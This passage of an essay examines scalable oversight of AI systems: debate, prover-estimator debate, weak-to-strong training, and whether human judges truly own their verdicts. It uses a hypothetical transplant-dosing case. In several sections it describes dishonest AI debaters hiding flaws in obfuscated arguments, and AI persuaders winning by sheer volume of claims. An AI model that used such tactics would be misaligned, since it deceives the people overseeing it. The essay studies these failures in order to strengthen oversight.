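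She therefore defers a great deal when she approves the answer. She accepts 999 steps because they survived a contest with a motivated critic, without weighing any reasons for them. She must trust the contest, even if she doesn't trust Alice at all. Alex Kontorovich's attitude to the Riemann proof was similar, except that the Lean checker he trusted had checked every step.

The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate between AI systems, hopes that people who rely on an answer will fully understand why it is correct, while "not deferring much to the model itself". The judge understands only one step in a thousand this way.

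The judge has endorsed the rules of the debate only if she weighed reasons for and against them, for example by asking how engineers trained the debaters or how often Bob finds a deliberately planted flaw. She can judge a debate without asking either question, just as a juror can reach a verdict without having an opinion about trial by jury.

If Bob had won, seeing one unsound step would have been enough for the judge to reject the argument, since it needs all 1,000 steps to be sound. A judge can therefore endorse rejecting a long argument far more fully than accepting it, though the claim might still be true for some other reason. This is awkward for a hospital, because it will mostly have to answer for the rules it adopted.

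Even the step the judge checks may involve deference. *AI safety via debate* describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what any of these terms mean can still see that the free functor must be unique. She has endorsed the inference, but she accepts its premises only because neither debater disputed them.

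In amplification, the person divides a claim into, say, ten subclaims, receives a reply to each, and decides what the replies show together. She has endorsed the combination, so if the replies are right, her answer is too. But she has checked none of them, so she defers to the model on the replies and whatever supports them. Nobody has looked for the weakest reply for her either. If each reply were right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would be wrong in almost one case out of ten.

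The person in amplification does have more say over the question than a debate judge has. She chooses the subclaims, which Alice chose in the debate, and her values determine how she weighs the replies. If her comparison of the transport systems ignores wheelchair users because she never asked about them, that omission is hers, and others can ask her to explain it. The answer may reflect her priorities quite well even though she knows little about whether it is true.

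### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

The judge trusts Bob to attack the weakest step. That trust would be misplaced if Bob could tell that Alice was wrong but not where.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate on physics problems, with people as both judges and debaters. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers or changed what they meant halfway through, so Barnes and Christiano revised the rules to stop them. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are so large that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

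Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A standard test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice insists that it is prime. She picks some smaller number and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below it, and none between it and RSA-2048 itself. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which. He can only say that her argument has a mistake somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof that the number is not prime.

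Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that sounds reasonable, would support her false answer, and has about an even chance of being true. She defends that subclaim in the same way, and repeats this until the error could lie in any of so many steps that each one is almost certainly sound.

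An honest debater may also need a long argument that a single mistake would ruin, and her opponent may insist that it contains a mistake he cannot find. Every step the judge checks in her argument will be sound, but so will nearly every step in a dishonest debater's argument. Barnes and Christiano see no general way for the judge to tell the two cases apart without checking a large part of the argument.

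If one of the 1,000 steps is flawed and Bob has no idea which, he can only guess, so Alice wins 999 debates out of 1,000. In each of those 999, the judge approves a flawed argument because the one step she checks is sound. Better judging would not help, since she already assesses that step correctly.

Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply beneath Barnes and Christiano's post, a person may divide a question into smaller ones that the model can't answer. She can't always tell the resulting tree of questions from a good one without expanding all of it.

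Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on debate only for arguments small enough to search, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not matter. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them, and suggest that for these people may need some way to trust what a model has learned from its training data. People who relied on that trust would be much closer to the clinicians in version B.

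### Estimating where a flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, now called the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a final step, which a person judges.

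Alice gains points only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. Before the final step there is no human judgement to compare Bob's estimates with, so the rules compare them with each other. If Bob called a claim very likely but now gives low probabilities to the subclaims that support it, Alice can gain points from the inconsistency.

In the 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw, Bob can give each of the ten subclaims a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a sound subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only a tenth. The error is a hundredth at the next level and a thousandth at the bottom. Alice gains very little from errors that small, so obfuscation is no longer worthwhile.

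Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty is Alice's best policy under these rules, assuming that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she relies on and that training comes close to an equilibrium in which Bob responds to her strategy as well as he can. The guarantee covers her answers on average, so individual verdicts can still be wrong.

The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that small errors about the subclaims must not make a large difference to the claim. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and 40 out of 60 do. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would give this claim a stability score of four, which means that if each study had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the verdict would have at most a 4 per cent chance of changing. A claim that needs all ten of its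 subclaims to be true is less stable and scores ten.

This number largely determines how many debates training requires. With three levels of subclaims and a score of four, it takes roughly 4³, or 64, debates before Bob's advantage over a dishonest Alice shows. A score of ten raises that to 10³, or 1,000, which is no better than letting Bob guess. If engineers set rules that require arguments more stable than any Alice can find, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true from false claims when the arguments for them are unstable. For mathematics, where one bad step ruins a proof, they suggest debaters could supply proofs for Lean to check.

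Bob must also be able to compute his estimates. The bound on his computation grows roughly eightfold with every subclaim added to a list, so a list of ten multiplies it by about a billion. The theory therefore assumes that the lists are short. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

The new rules don't increase what the judge endorses. She still judges one final step, and she hears less than before because estimates replace Bob's counterarguments. The rules are more useful to the people who run the training, who can tell from Alice's average points over many debates whether training has worked. Anyone who weighs that evidence has a reason to endorse the mechanism, but the judge of a single debate doesn't have the evidence unless someone shows it to her.

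### The doctor's verdict

Suppose the argument for the dosing rule in version A was structured like the 1,000-step argument. The critic challenged the claim that lower doses were safe for older patients, then the evidence from one hospital, and finally one set of blood tests. The doctor read the results, found the concentrations within the target range, and decided in favor of the rule. She endorsed an interpretation of some blood tests and perhaps the line of argument that led to it. The patients who later lost their organs belonged to a group covered in another branch of the argument, which the critic did not challenge.

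The critic may have had no information about the danger, or it may have detected a flaw in the argument without being able to locate it. In either case, the rule would have looked almost the same to the doctor as a sound one.

When the families ask about their relatives' doses, she can tell them that a critic trained to find mistakes raised no objection on that point. That is a reason to have trusted the debate but not a reason for the doses themselves, so she deferred on the point that matters most to the families. How good her answer is depends on whether such critics had found dangers to small groups of patients in other debates, which she could have asked beforehand.

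What the doctor endorses also depends on which claim she thought she was judging. A few mistaken results would not overturn the claim that the new rule keeps more patients within the target range than the old one. But the claim that the new rule is safe for every group of patients is false if a single group is at risk. The critic's silence therefore supports the first claim much better than the second, but a doctor who hears one debate and gives one verdict could easily take it as support for both.

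If the hospital had used amplification, she would have divided the question herself. Asking about each group separately would have given her an answer about the harmed patients, though perhaps a wrong one. If she had left those patients out, she would have had to explain why.

The hospital could also have demanded a fuller record. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids obfuscation but requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a heavy burden. The doctor would have had no time to read most of it. But after the patients lost their organs, investigators could have looked up the step about those patients and asked whether anyone could have known it was wrong.

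## Is the judge's approval her own judgement?

The doctor in version A endorsed a small part of the argument for the dosing rule and deferred on the rest. Even the part she endorsed may not have been entirely her own judgement. Engineers had trained the debaters to win her over, and before either debater began, she may already have trusted the system that proposed the rule.

### Why reasons matter

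Kozlovski retells a version of the Herbert case by Baum and colleagues, in which Herbert uses a program that ranks job applicants without giving reasons. The program recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. Herbert reasonably believes that it is unbiased, since it is accredited, and he follows its recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he could not have known that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not to blame for the discrimination, because a person is responsible for an action only if she could have known what she was doing under the description that matters.

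Suppose Herbert had put April among his top three before he saw the program's ranking. The program may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may simply be biased. Without its reasons Herbert cannot tell, so his choice is arbitrary either way. Advice is most useful when it differs from the recipient's own view, but when that advice is unexplained, a recipient like Herbert has no good basis for choosing between the two. Baum and colleagues want such programs to show which facts they used, whether each counted for or against the applicant, and how strongly.

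*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser 2024) is more about authorship than blame. In its example, a recruiter named Susan values diversity and a good work ethic, is wary of workaholics, and sometimes puts team spirit first. When she chooses a candidate by these standards, the decision is hers because it expresses what she values. She then starts using a program that recommends candidates, but she cannot see how it weighs experience against education or what it does about gender balance. Zeiser says an attributability gap opens when a tool relies on values its user has not endorsed and those values strongly affect the outcome. Zeiser does not think the gap closes if the program's values happen to match Susan's, since she had no insight into them.

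Susan could inspect the program's values and endorse them, or adjust them until they matched her own. She could also use a program that reports facts and leaves the verdict to her. Zeiser warns that even such a program would not keep other people's values out of her decision, because someone had to choose what it measures and whose data it learns from.

Debate seems to give Herbert and Susan what they lack. One debater could tell Herbert that people like April tend to leave, and the other could ask for the figures or show that the program ranks equally qualified white applicants higher. Susan could hear one debater argue for the most experienced candidate and the other for the best colleague, then decide which matters more to her. The program's explanation would give them only one side, while in a debate one debater has an incentive to find the other. The doctor could likewise hear both the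 benefits and the risks of lower doses.

### Does it have to be the real reason?

A debater's argument may have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Kozlovski notes that the usual tools for explaining a model may offer only a plausible story, and quotes Barez and colleagues' warning that the reasoning a language model writes out can be convincing without reflecting how the model decided. Debate training does not protect against this because it rewards a debater for winning, even if the system reached its answer some other way.

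Baum and colleagues would consider this a serious failure, because they want Herbert to learn what actually caused the program's recommendation. A judge who assesses the argument itself does not need to know that, just as nobody has to know how Claude found the Riemann proof in order to check it. Kozlovski briefly mentions a case in which the program recommends against April because of her skin colour, and it later emerges that she forged her diploma. He sets it aside as a right decision reached by coincidence. It is a coincidence if Herbert followed the program blindly, but if a debater told him about the diploma, and he checked the claim and rejected April because of it, he decided for a good reason of his own.

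He would still want to know about the bias, because he will use the program again tomorrow. The forged diploma justifies rejecting one applicant but is irrelevant to the next. A dosing rule is more like the program than a single rejection, because it will set doses for future patients. The doctor can ignore how the AI system discovered the rule, but she needs to know how it selects patients for lower doses. Suppose a debater defends the lower doses by arguing that these patients break the drug down slowly, and this is true of every patient discussed. If the rule actually selects patients by age, it will also lower the dose of an old man who breaks the drug down quickly. The doctor would then have endorsed an argument for a different rule from the one her hospital adopted. The opposing debater could expose the mismatch only if it found such a patient.

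### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even complete and honest reasons may not single out one option. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. There are strong reasons for each, and neither may be better. They are not equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and for most people it would not. More information about the two careers might not help.

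Kozlovski thinks this is a problem for anyone who expects explanations to close responsibility gaps. He imagines a meal-planning program that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether the pear's sweetness was a good reason to choose the pear. The program answers yes and repeats that the banana is creamy. This gives the user a reason to choose the banana, but no reason to choose it over the pear.

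The same omission is serious when a system recommends that patient A receive an organ before patient B. A doctor who can cite only A's age has no answer for B's family, because other facts favoured B. If the designers built the system to settle such cases by a fixed formula, she would also need to know which trade-offs it contains. Kozlovski doubts that precise weights would always help her, since the considerations may have no common unit of measurement. He adds that a system may use thousands of variables that each contribute very little, so an explanation that singles out one would mislead her.

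Debate handles the banana example better than an explanation does, because the other debater argues for the pear. But a debate always produces a winner, even when the reasons leave the question open. Then either a debater's skill or the judge's priorities must decide the outcome.

The judge's priorities can be a reasonable way to decide. Kozlovski discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that when the arguments don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. If Chang is right, the doctor's verdict may be most fully her own in these cases. Suppose that, for every thousand patients, the new rule would spare thirty serious toxic effects but cause two to lose their organs. A debate can establish those numbers but may not settle whether the trade-off is worth making. If the doctor recognises this and accepts the trade-off, she has made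 a value judgement that the families can challenge and she can defend.

She could also make the same choice without noticing it, by concluding that the winning debater had proved that the rule was better. Kozlovski has a related worry about people who use decision-support systems. When several options are reasonable, they may be reluctant to contest the one the system recommends, and they lose some of their ownership of the decision.

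### Persuasion and manipulation

The debaters' skill may instead decide whether the judge approves, and AI systems have become very skilled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 written conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

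The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, an AI system raised charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

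The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

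These listeners heard only one side, so the result does not carry over directly to debate. An equally able opponent can answer false claims, and under the rules of *AI safety via debate* it needs to refute only one of them to win. A debater who made 37 claims would give its opponent 37 to attack. But the rule protects the judge only if she applies it strictly. If a long list impresses her, she may forgive the one claim that turned out to be false.

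Ownership fails under manipulation, as Fischer and Ravizza hold, but being misled is not the same as being manipulated. If a debater convinced the doctor with an invented blood test, the doctor would have weighed false evidence in her usual way. The judgement would still be hers, though she might have an excuse for it. Manipulation, such as through subliminal messages or secret conditioning, interferes with the weighing, so that her judgement no longer depends on how good the reasons are.

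Volume is harder to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, the listener is responding to reasons. But people may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. A judge who does that is relying on a cue that a debater can produce at will, rather than weighing the arguments. If long lists won debates, training would reward debaters for producing them, even if no engineer intended this.

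It seems fair to call this manipulation when the debate moves too fast for the judge to do anything else. A hospital could reduce the danger by limiting the length and pace of what the debaters say, and *AI safety via debate* already proposes short statements. Telling the judge she is listening to an AI would probably help less. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

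In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about the policy proposals, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had also shrunk, from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the fading is not a sign of manipulation. But it would be a problem for the doctor, because the families come to her within a year, and by then she may no longer find her own verdict convincing. She could answer them better if she had written down her reasons on the day of the verdict.

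### How often are judges right?

If skill decided debates regardless of the truth, judges would be no more accurate after a debate than before it. Researchers have usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time by design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debate did better than consultancy in those experiments, as it had in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues.

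Newer experiments with human judges had similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell slightly after a consultancy, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right.

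*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries, with precautions against judges already knowing the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because judges in the debates started ten points below those in the consultancies and finished only nine points above them. On related questions, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

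These judges were responding to something in the arguments that is correlated with the truth, as we would expect of people who weigh reasons. But even in the better of the two results, three in ten judgements were wrong. A hospital that relied on such judges would need another check before changing anyone's dose.

### Weighing or deferring?

Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, because a judge who defers to the consultant will be right only half the time. In practice, people consult AI systems that give the answer they rate as best, and these systems are often right. A debate judge would have to do better than someone who simply accepted that answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied what they call open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. In *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the 2025 paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say that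 both they and Kenton's team found open consultancy hard to beat reliably, and that they knew of no published test in which any scalable oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

People can appear to oversee a model well while mostly deferring to it. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the participants' attempts, all on questions of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, and people who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

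This strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone, even if the person never weighs an argument. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60. She will get about 55 right. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of question will get about 70. If she answers the 40 she knows and copies the model on the rest, she will get about 82. She corrects the model only on questions she could have answered without it, so she would be no help with questions beyond her knowledge. The same analysis found no such pattern in another task, which asked about stories too long for participants to read in the time allowed. Few people would have known an answer to those questions without the model.

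Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could check a model on unfamiliar subjects. They recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first said how likely they thought each one was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model they knew was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. Finally, they did about 20 minutes of online research without AI and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

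The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them got 73 per cent of the questions right and the others got 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 had got 75 per cent right, so participants would have done as well by accepting all of its answers and skipping about 16 hours of research each. In a preliminary experiment with an older model, people who questioned the model freely got 69 per cent right, worse than the model's own 75 per cent. Others who also read a short argument for each answer got 73 per cent, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

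In the main experiment, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the answer and concluded that it must be right. Becoming more confident after finding nothing can be reasonable. If someone is 75 per cent sure of an answer, and her research would expose three in ten wrong answers, finding nothing against it should make her about 81 per cent sure. But her average confidence across all wrong answers should fall to about 57 per cent, because she would reject the ones she exposed. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which is hard to explain without confirmation bias unless they had trusted GPT-4 far too little beforehand. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

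Recchia and colleagues say that their null results provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. They tested two simple methods on questions with only two answers and did not test debates with several turns. Their participants were not experts, and the results might differ for experts or for easier questions. The experts estimated that only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

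Debate has one clear advantage here, because the judge cannot simply defer to a model when two copies of it argue opposite sides. But she can still defer if she knows, or thinks she knows, which answer the model prefers. The doctor in version A knew, because an AI system had proposed the rule. If she assumed that this system was probably right, she may have taken the argument for the rule as confirmation and the argument against it as a formality. When the critic found nothing she could recognise as a serious flaw, she may have become more confident, like the participant who found nothing to dispute GPT-4. However, a trained critic's failure to find a serious flaw is better evidence than a layperson's.

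### The law on borrowed decisions

European law also has to distinguish between a decision that a person makes and one that she merely passes on. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted in Zeiser). A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

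The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who was refused a loan after a poor score wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

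The court asked how much the outcome depended on the score, even though a lender made the final decision. A similar question is useful for debate. Would the doctor still have approved the new rule if the AI system had recommended keeping the old protocol and the debaters had made exactly the same arguments? If not, she was relying more on the system's recommendation than on the arguments. The hospital could find out how common this is by hiding the recommendation from some judges and comparing their verdicts with those of judges who know it.

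The comparison with SCHUFA is limited because the ruling concerns duties under data protection law and does not settle who is morally responsible for a refused loan. The doctor may also have good reason to give weight to the system's recommendation, if its earlier rules turned out well. In that case she should tell the families that she partly deferred to it, rather than present her verdict as the result of the debate alone.

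### The doctor and the four tests

The doctor should pass the test of awareness easily, as long as the hospital tells her before the debate that she will have to answer for her verdict. She passes the test of independence if the debaters gave her reasons at a pace that let her weigh them. If one of them won by making more claims than she could weigh, the verdict is partly the work of whoever trained that debater to do so, or failed to stop it.

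The test of understanding is harder for the judge to pass, because it concerns the system, while she has mainly learned about the argument. Even if she can explain the blood tests, she may not know how often the system's rules fail, which patients they fail, or how often judges approve a bad rule after a debate. So she falls short on the behaviour reading. She does somewhat better on the reasons reading, but only if the argument she heard describes how the rule really sets doses, and only for the part of the argument she followed.

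The engineers may know the system's record, but they didn't hear the debate, and they expect the doctor to make the medical decision. This division fails the test of unity for the same reason as the one between the programmers and the commanders. The hospital could repair it without turning the doctor into an engineer. Before the debate, it could show her which patients the system's earlier rules had harmed, and how often critics had exposed flaws that engineers planted. She could then ask the debaters about patients like those. Without that record, she would have to hope that one of the debaters brought them up to gain an advantage.

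## What do human labels settle in weak-to-strong training?

The clinicians in version B of the transplant case never heard an argument for the dosing rule, so any part of the rule that is theirs must have come from their labels.

### A small model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues had no models far more capable than people to experiment on when they introduced weak-to-strong training, so they used a small language model to represent the human supervisor and a large one to represent the more capable model.

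1. Engineers fine-tune the small model, called the supervisor, on questions with the right answers attached. The supervisor then labels a fresh set of questions, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune the large model, called the student, on those labels. The student never sees the right answers.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the right answers. Its score is the ceiling, because it shows how well the large model can do with perfect labels.

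All three models then take the same test, and Burns and colleagues calculate how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student has covered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The supervisor gets 700 right, the student 850 and the ceiling model 900. The student has recovered 150 of the 200 questions between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.75. A student that did no better than its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on the right answers would score 1.

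Most experiments on weak-to-strong training have no human supervisor. Burns and colleagues count this as an advantage because experiments without people are quick to run. They also knew the right answers to their test questions, but a hospital would not know the right doses for its hardest cases. The medical director in version B could therefore calculate the gap recovered only for cases that somebody had already settled.

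### How much of the gap do students recover?

Burns and colleagues tried the method on 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. Student models recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

On chess puzzles, the student could recover over 40 per cent of the gap when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Some students did worse after fine-tuning on the labels than before. Training a series of models, each on labels from the slightly smaller one before it, improved the results.

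The worst results came from reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. Further training on the replies alone, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. This exception is awkward because developers usually use reward models to pass human preferences on to a chatbot.

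### Letting the student keep its own answer

Burns and colleagues say that with unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. They wanted the student to learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes, so they changed the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

The loss normally measures how far the student's answer is from the label. The confidence loss measures how far it is from a mixture of the label and the student's own answer, with that answer rounded to a definite yes or no. Over the first fifth of training, the rounded answer's share of the mixture rises from zero to three quarters for the largest students and to half for the others.

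For example, suppose the label gives yes a probability of 0, but the student gives it 80 per cent, which the method rounds to yes. Ordinary training would pull the student from 80 per cent towards 0. When the student's rounded answer counts for three quarters of the target, the target is 75 per cent, so the student barely changes and still answers yes.

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. The improvement came mainly from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the right answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

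If the engineers in version B had used this method with a large model, a clinician's label would have made up only a quarter of the target for her own patient.

### Where the student and supervisor differ

In the 1,000-question example, the student got 150 more questions right than the supervisor, so it must sometimes have disagreed with the supervisor. The scores also limit how often the two could have disagreed. Each question has only two answers, so they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

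Let n be the number of questions that the student gets wrong and the supervisor gets right. To finish 150 ahead, the student must correct 150 + n of the supervisor's errors, so the two differ on 150 + 2n questions.

If the student makes no new mistakes, n is 0 and the student and supervisor differ on 150 questions. The student gets only 150 questions wrong in total, so n is at most 150. At that maximum they differ on 450 questions, because the student has corrected all 300 of the supervisor's errors and made 150 errors of its own.

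If the supervisor is instead a clinician who would get 700 of the questions right, she would have given the opposite answer wherever the model improves on her. She might change her mind if she heard a good argument, but in weak-to-strong training nobody gives her one. She would therefore not have endorsed the outputs that make the model more accurate than she is.

The same arithmetic is a problem for a hospital that hopes to keep control by giving her a veto. If she overruled every answer she disagreed with, the final answers would all be hers, and 700 would be right, as before. She would do better if she deferred to the model whenever they disagreed, since it is right in all 150 of those cases at one extreme and in 300 of 450 at the other, but then her view would never affect the result.

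Burns and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the student agreeing with its supervisor too often. Their agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In the example, the two would then differ on fewer than 300 questions, so the student would have kept more than 75 of the supervisor's 300 errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

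### Where do the extra right answers come from?

It is surprising that the student can do better than its supervisor, because it learns only from the supervisor's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how this can happen when answers are numbers and error is the average squared distance from the truth. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the distance that remains between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training.

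In a small example, four patients each need 5 mg of a drug, but the supervisor's labels are 4, 5, 7 and 8 mg. The student can only learn rules that give everyone the same dose, so it learns 6 mg, the dose with the smallest average squared distance from the labels. The supervisor's squared errors are 1, 0, 4 and 9, an average of 3.5, while the student's are all 1. The student's squared distances from the labels are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so the misfit, their average, is 2.5. This equals the improvement in average squared error, from 3.5 to 1.

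The student did not learn the scatter in the labels because none of its available rules could reproduce that scatter. But the labels were also 1 mg too high on average, and the student learned that error in full.

Real students are much less restricted. Charikar and colleagues compare a strong model to someone who already speaks several languages and is now learning Italian. Her Spanish and French make the right patterns easy to express, so she can pick them up from imperfect lessons. Their proof assumes that the student can represent the truth, that it finds the closest fit to the labels, and that any blend of two rules it can learn is also learnable. They also prove a version in which the student can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels.

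This result does not apply to a count of right answers. In the 1,000-question example, the improvement of 150 is at most the number of differences, which lies between 150 and 450. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, but it measures error by the probabilities a model gives to its answers.

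Another explanation depends on when training stops. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) follows a 2025 design by Medvedev and colleagues, in which student and supervisor are simple networks that differ only in size. The student learns the main pattern in the labels early in training and most of the supervisor's mistakes later. Stopping at the right moment therefore avoids most of those mistakes, whereas a student trained indefinitely reproduces the supervisor.

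Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the improvement. On a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the student's error can be no smaller than the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. Oliveira and Paquette showed that stopping training at the right time gets the student roughly to this limit when the target is a single simple pattern. Their result depends on an approximation that they checked numerically but did not prove. When the target combines several patterns, the best time to stop may differ between them, so the improvement can be smaller.

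Engineers have to guess when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues could recover about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap by stopping when the student did best on the right answers, rather than when it agreed most with the supervisor's labels. They call this cheating because the supervisor doesn't have the right answers.

In both explanations, the improvement comes from the student's inductive bias, either in the rules it can easily learn or in the order it learns them. The labels have to be roughly right, but the labellers do not decide which of their errors the student will drop.

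### Errors that are easy to copy

Two equally accurate sets of labels can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues made some labels by flipping correct answers at random. These errors had no pattern for the student to copy, and with enough data it became much more accurate than the labels. They made others so that the student could predict the supervisor's labels exactly, and it then improved very little.

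In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question. Students then recovered only about 0.2 per cent of the gap with ordinary training, compared with roughly 20 per cent on the original tasks, and about 5 per cent with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 80 per cent.

Because language models learn from human writing, they may be much better at predicting the mistakes in human labels than those in a small model's labels. If doctors tend to underdose some group of patients for the same reason, a student trained on their labels could learn that habit too. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may look better than they would with a human supervisor.

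The clinicians in version B tried to avoid errors by labelling only cases where they felt sure, which leaves the problem of generalising from easy cases to hard ones. In their announcement, Burns and colleagues said that the student generalised correctly even to hard problems where the small model had failed. But they also trained models on chess puzzles that human players find easy, with the correct moves as labels. Those models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

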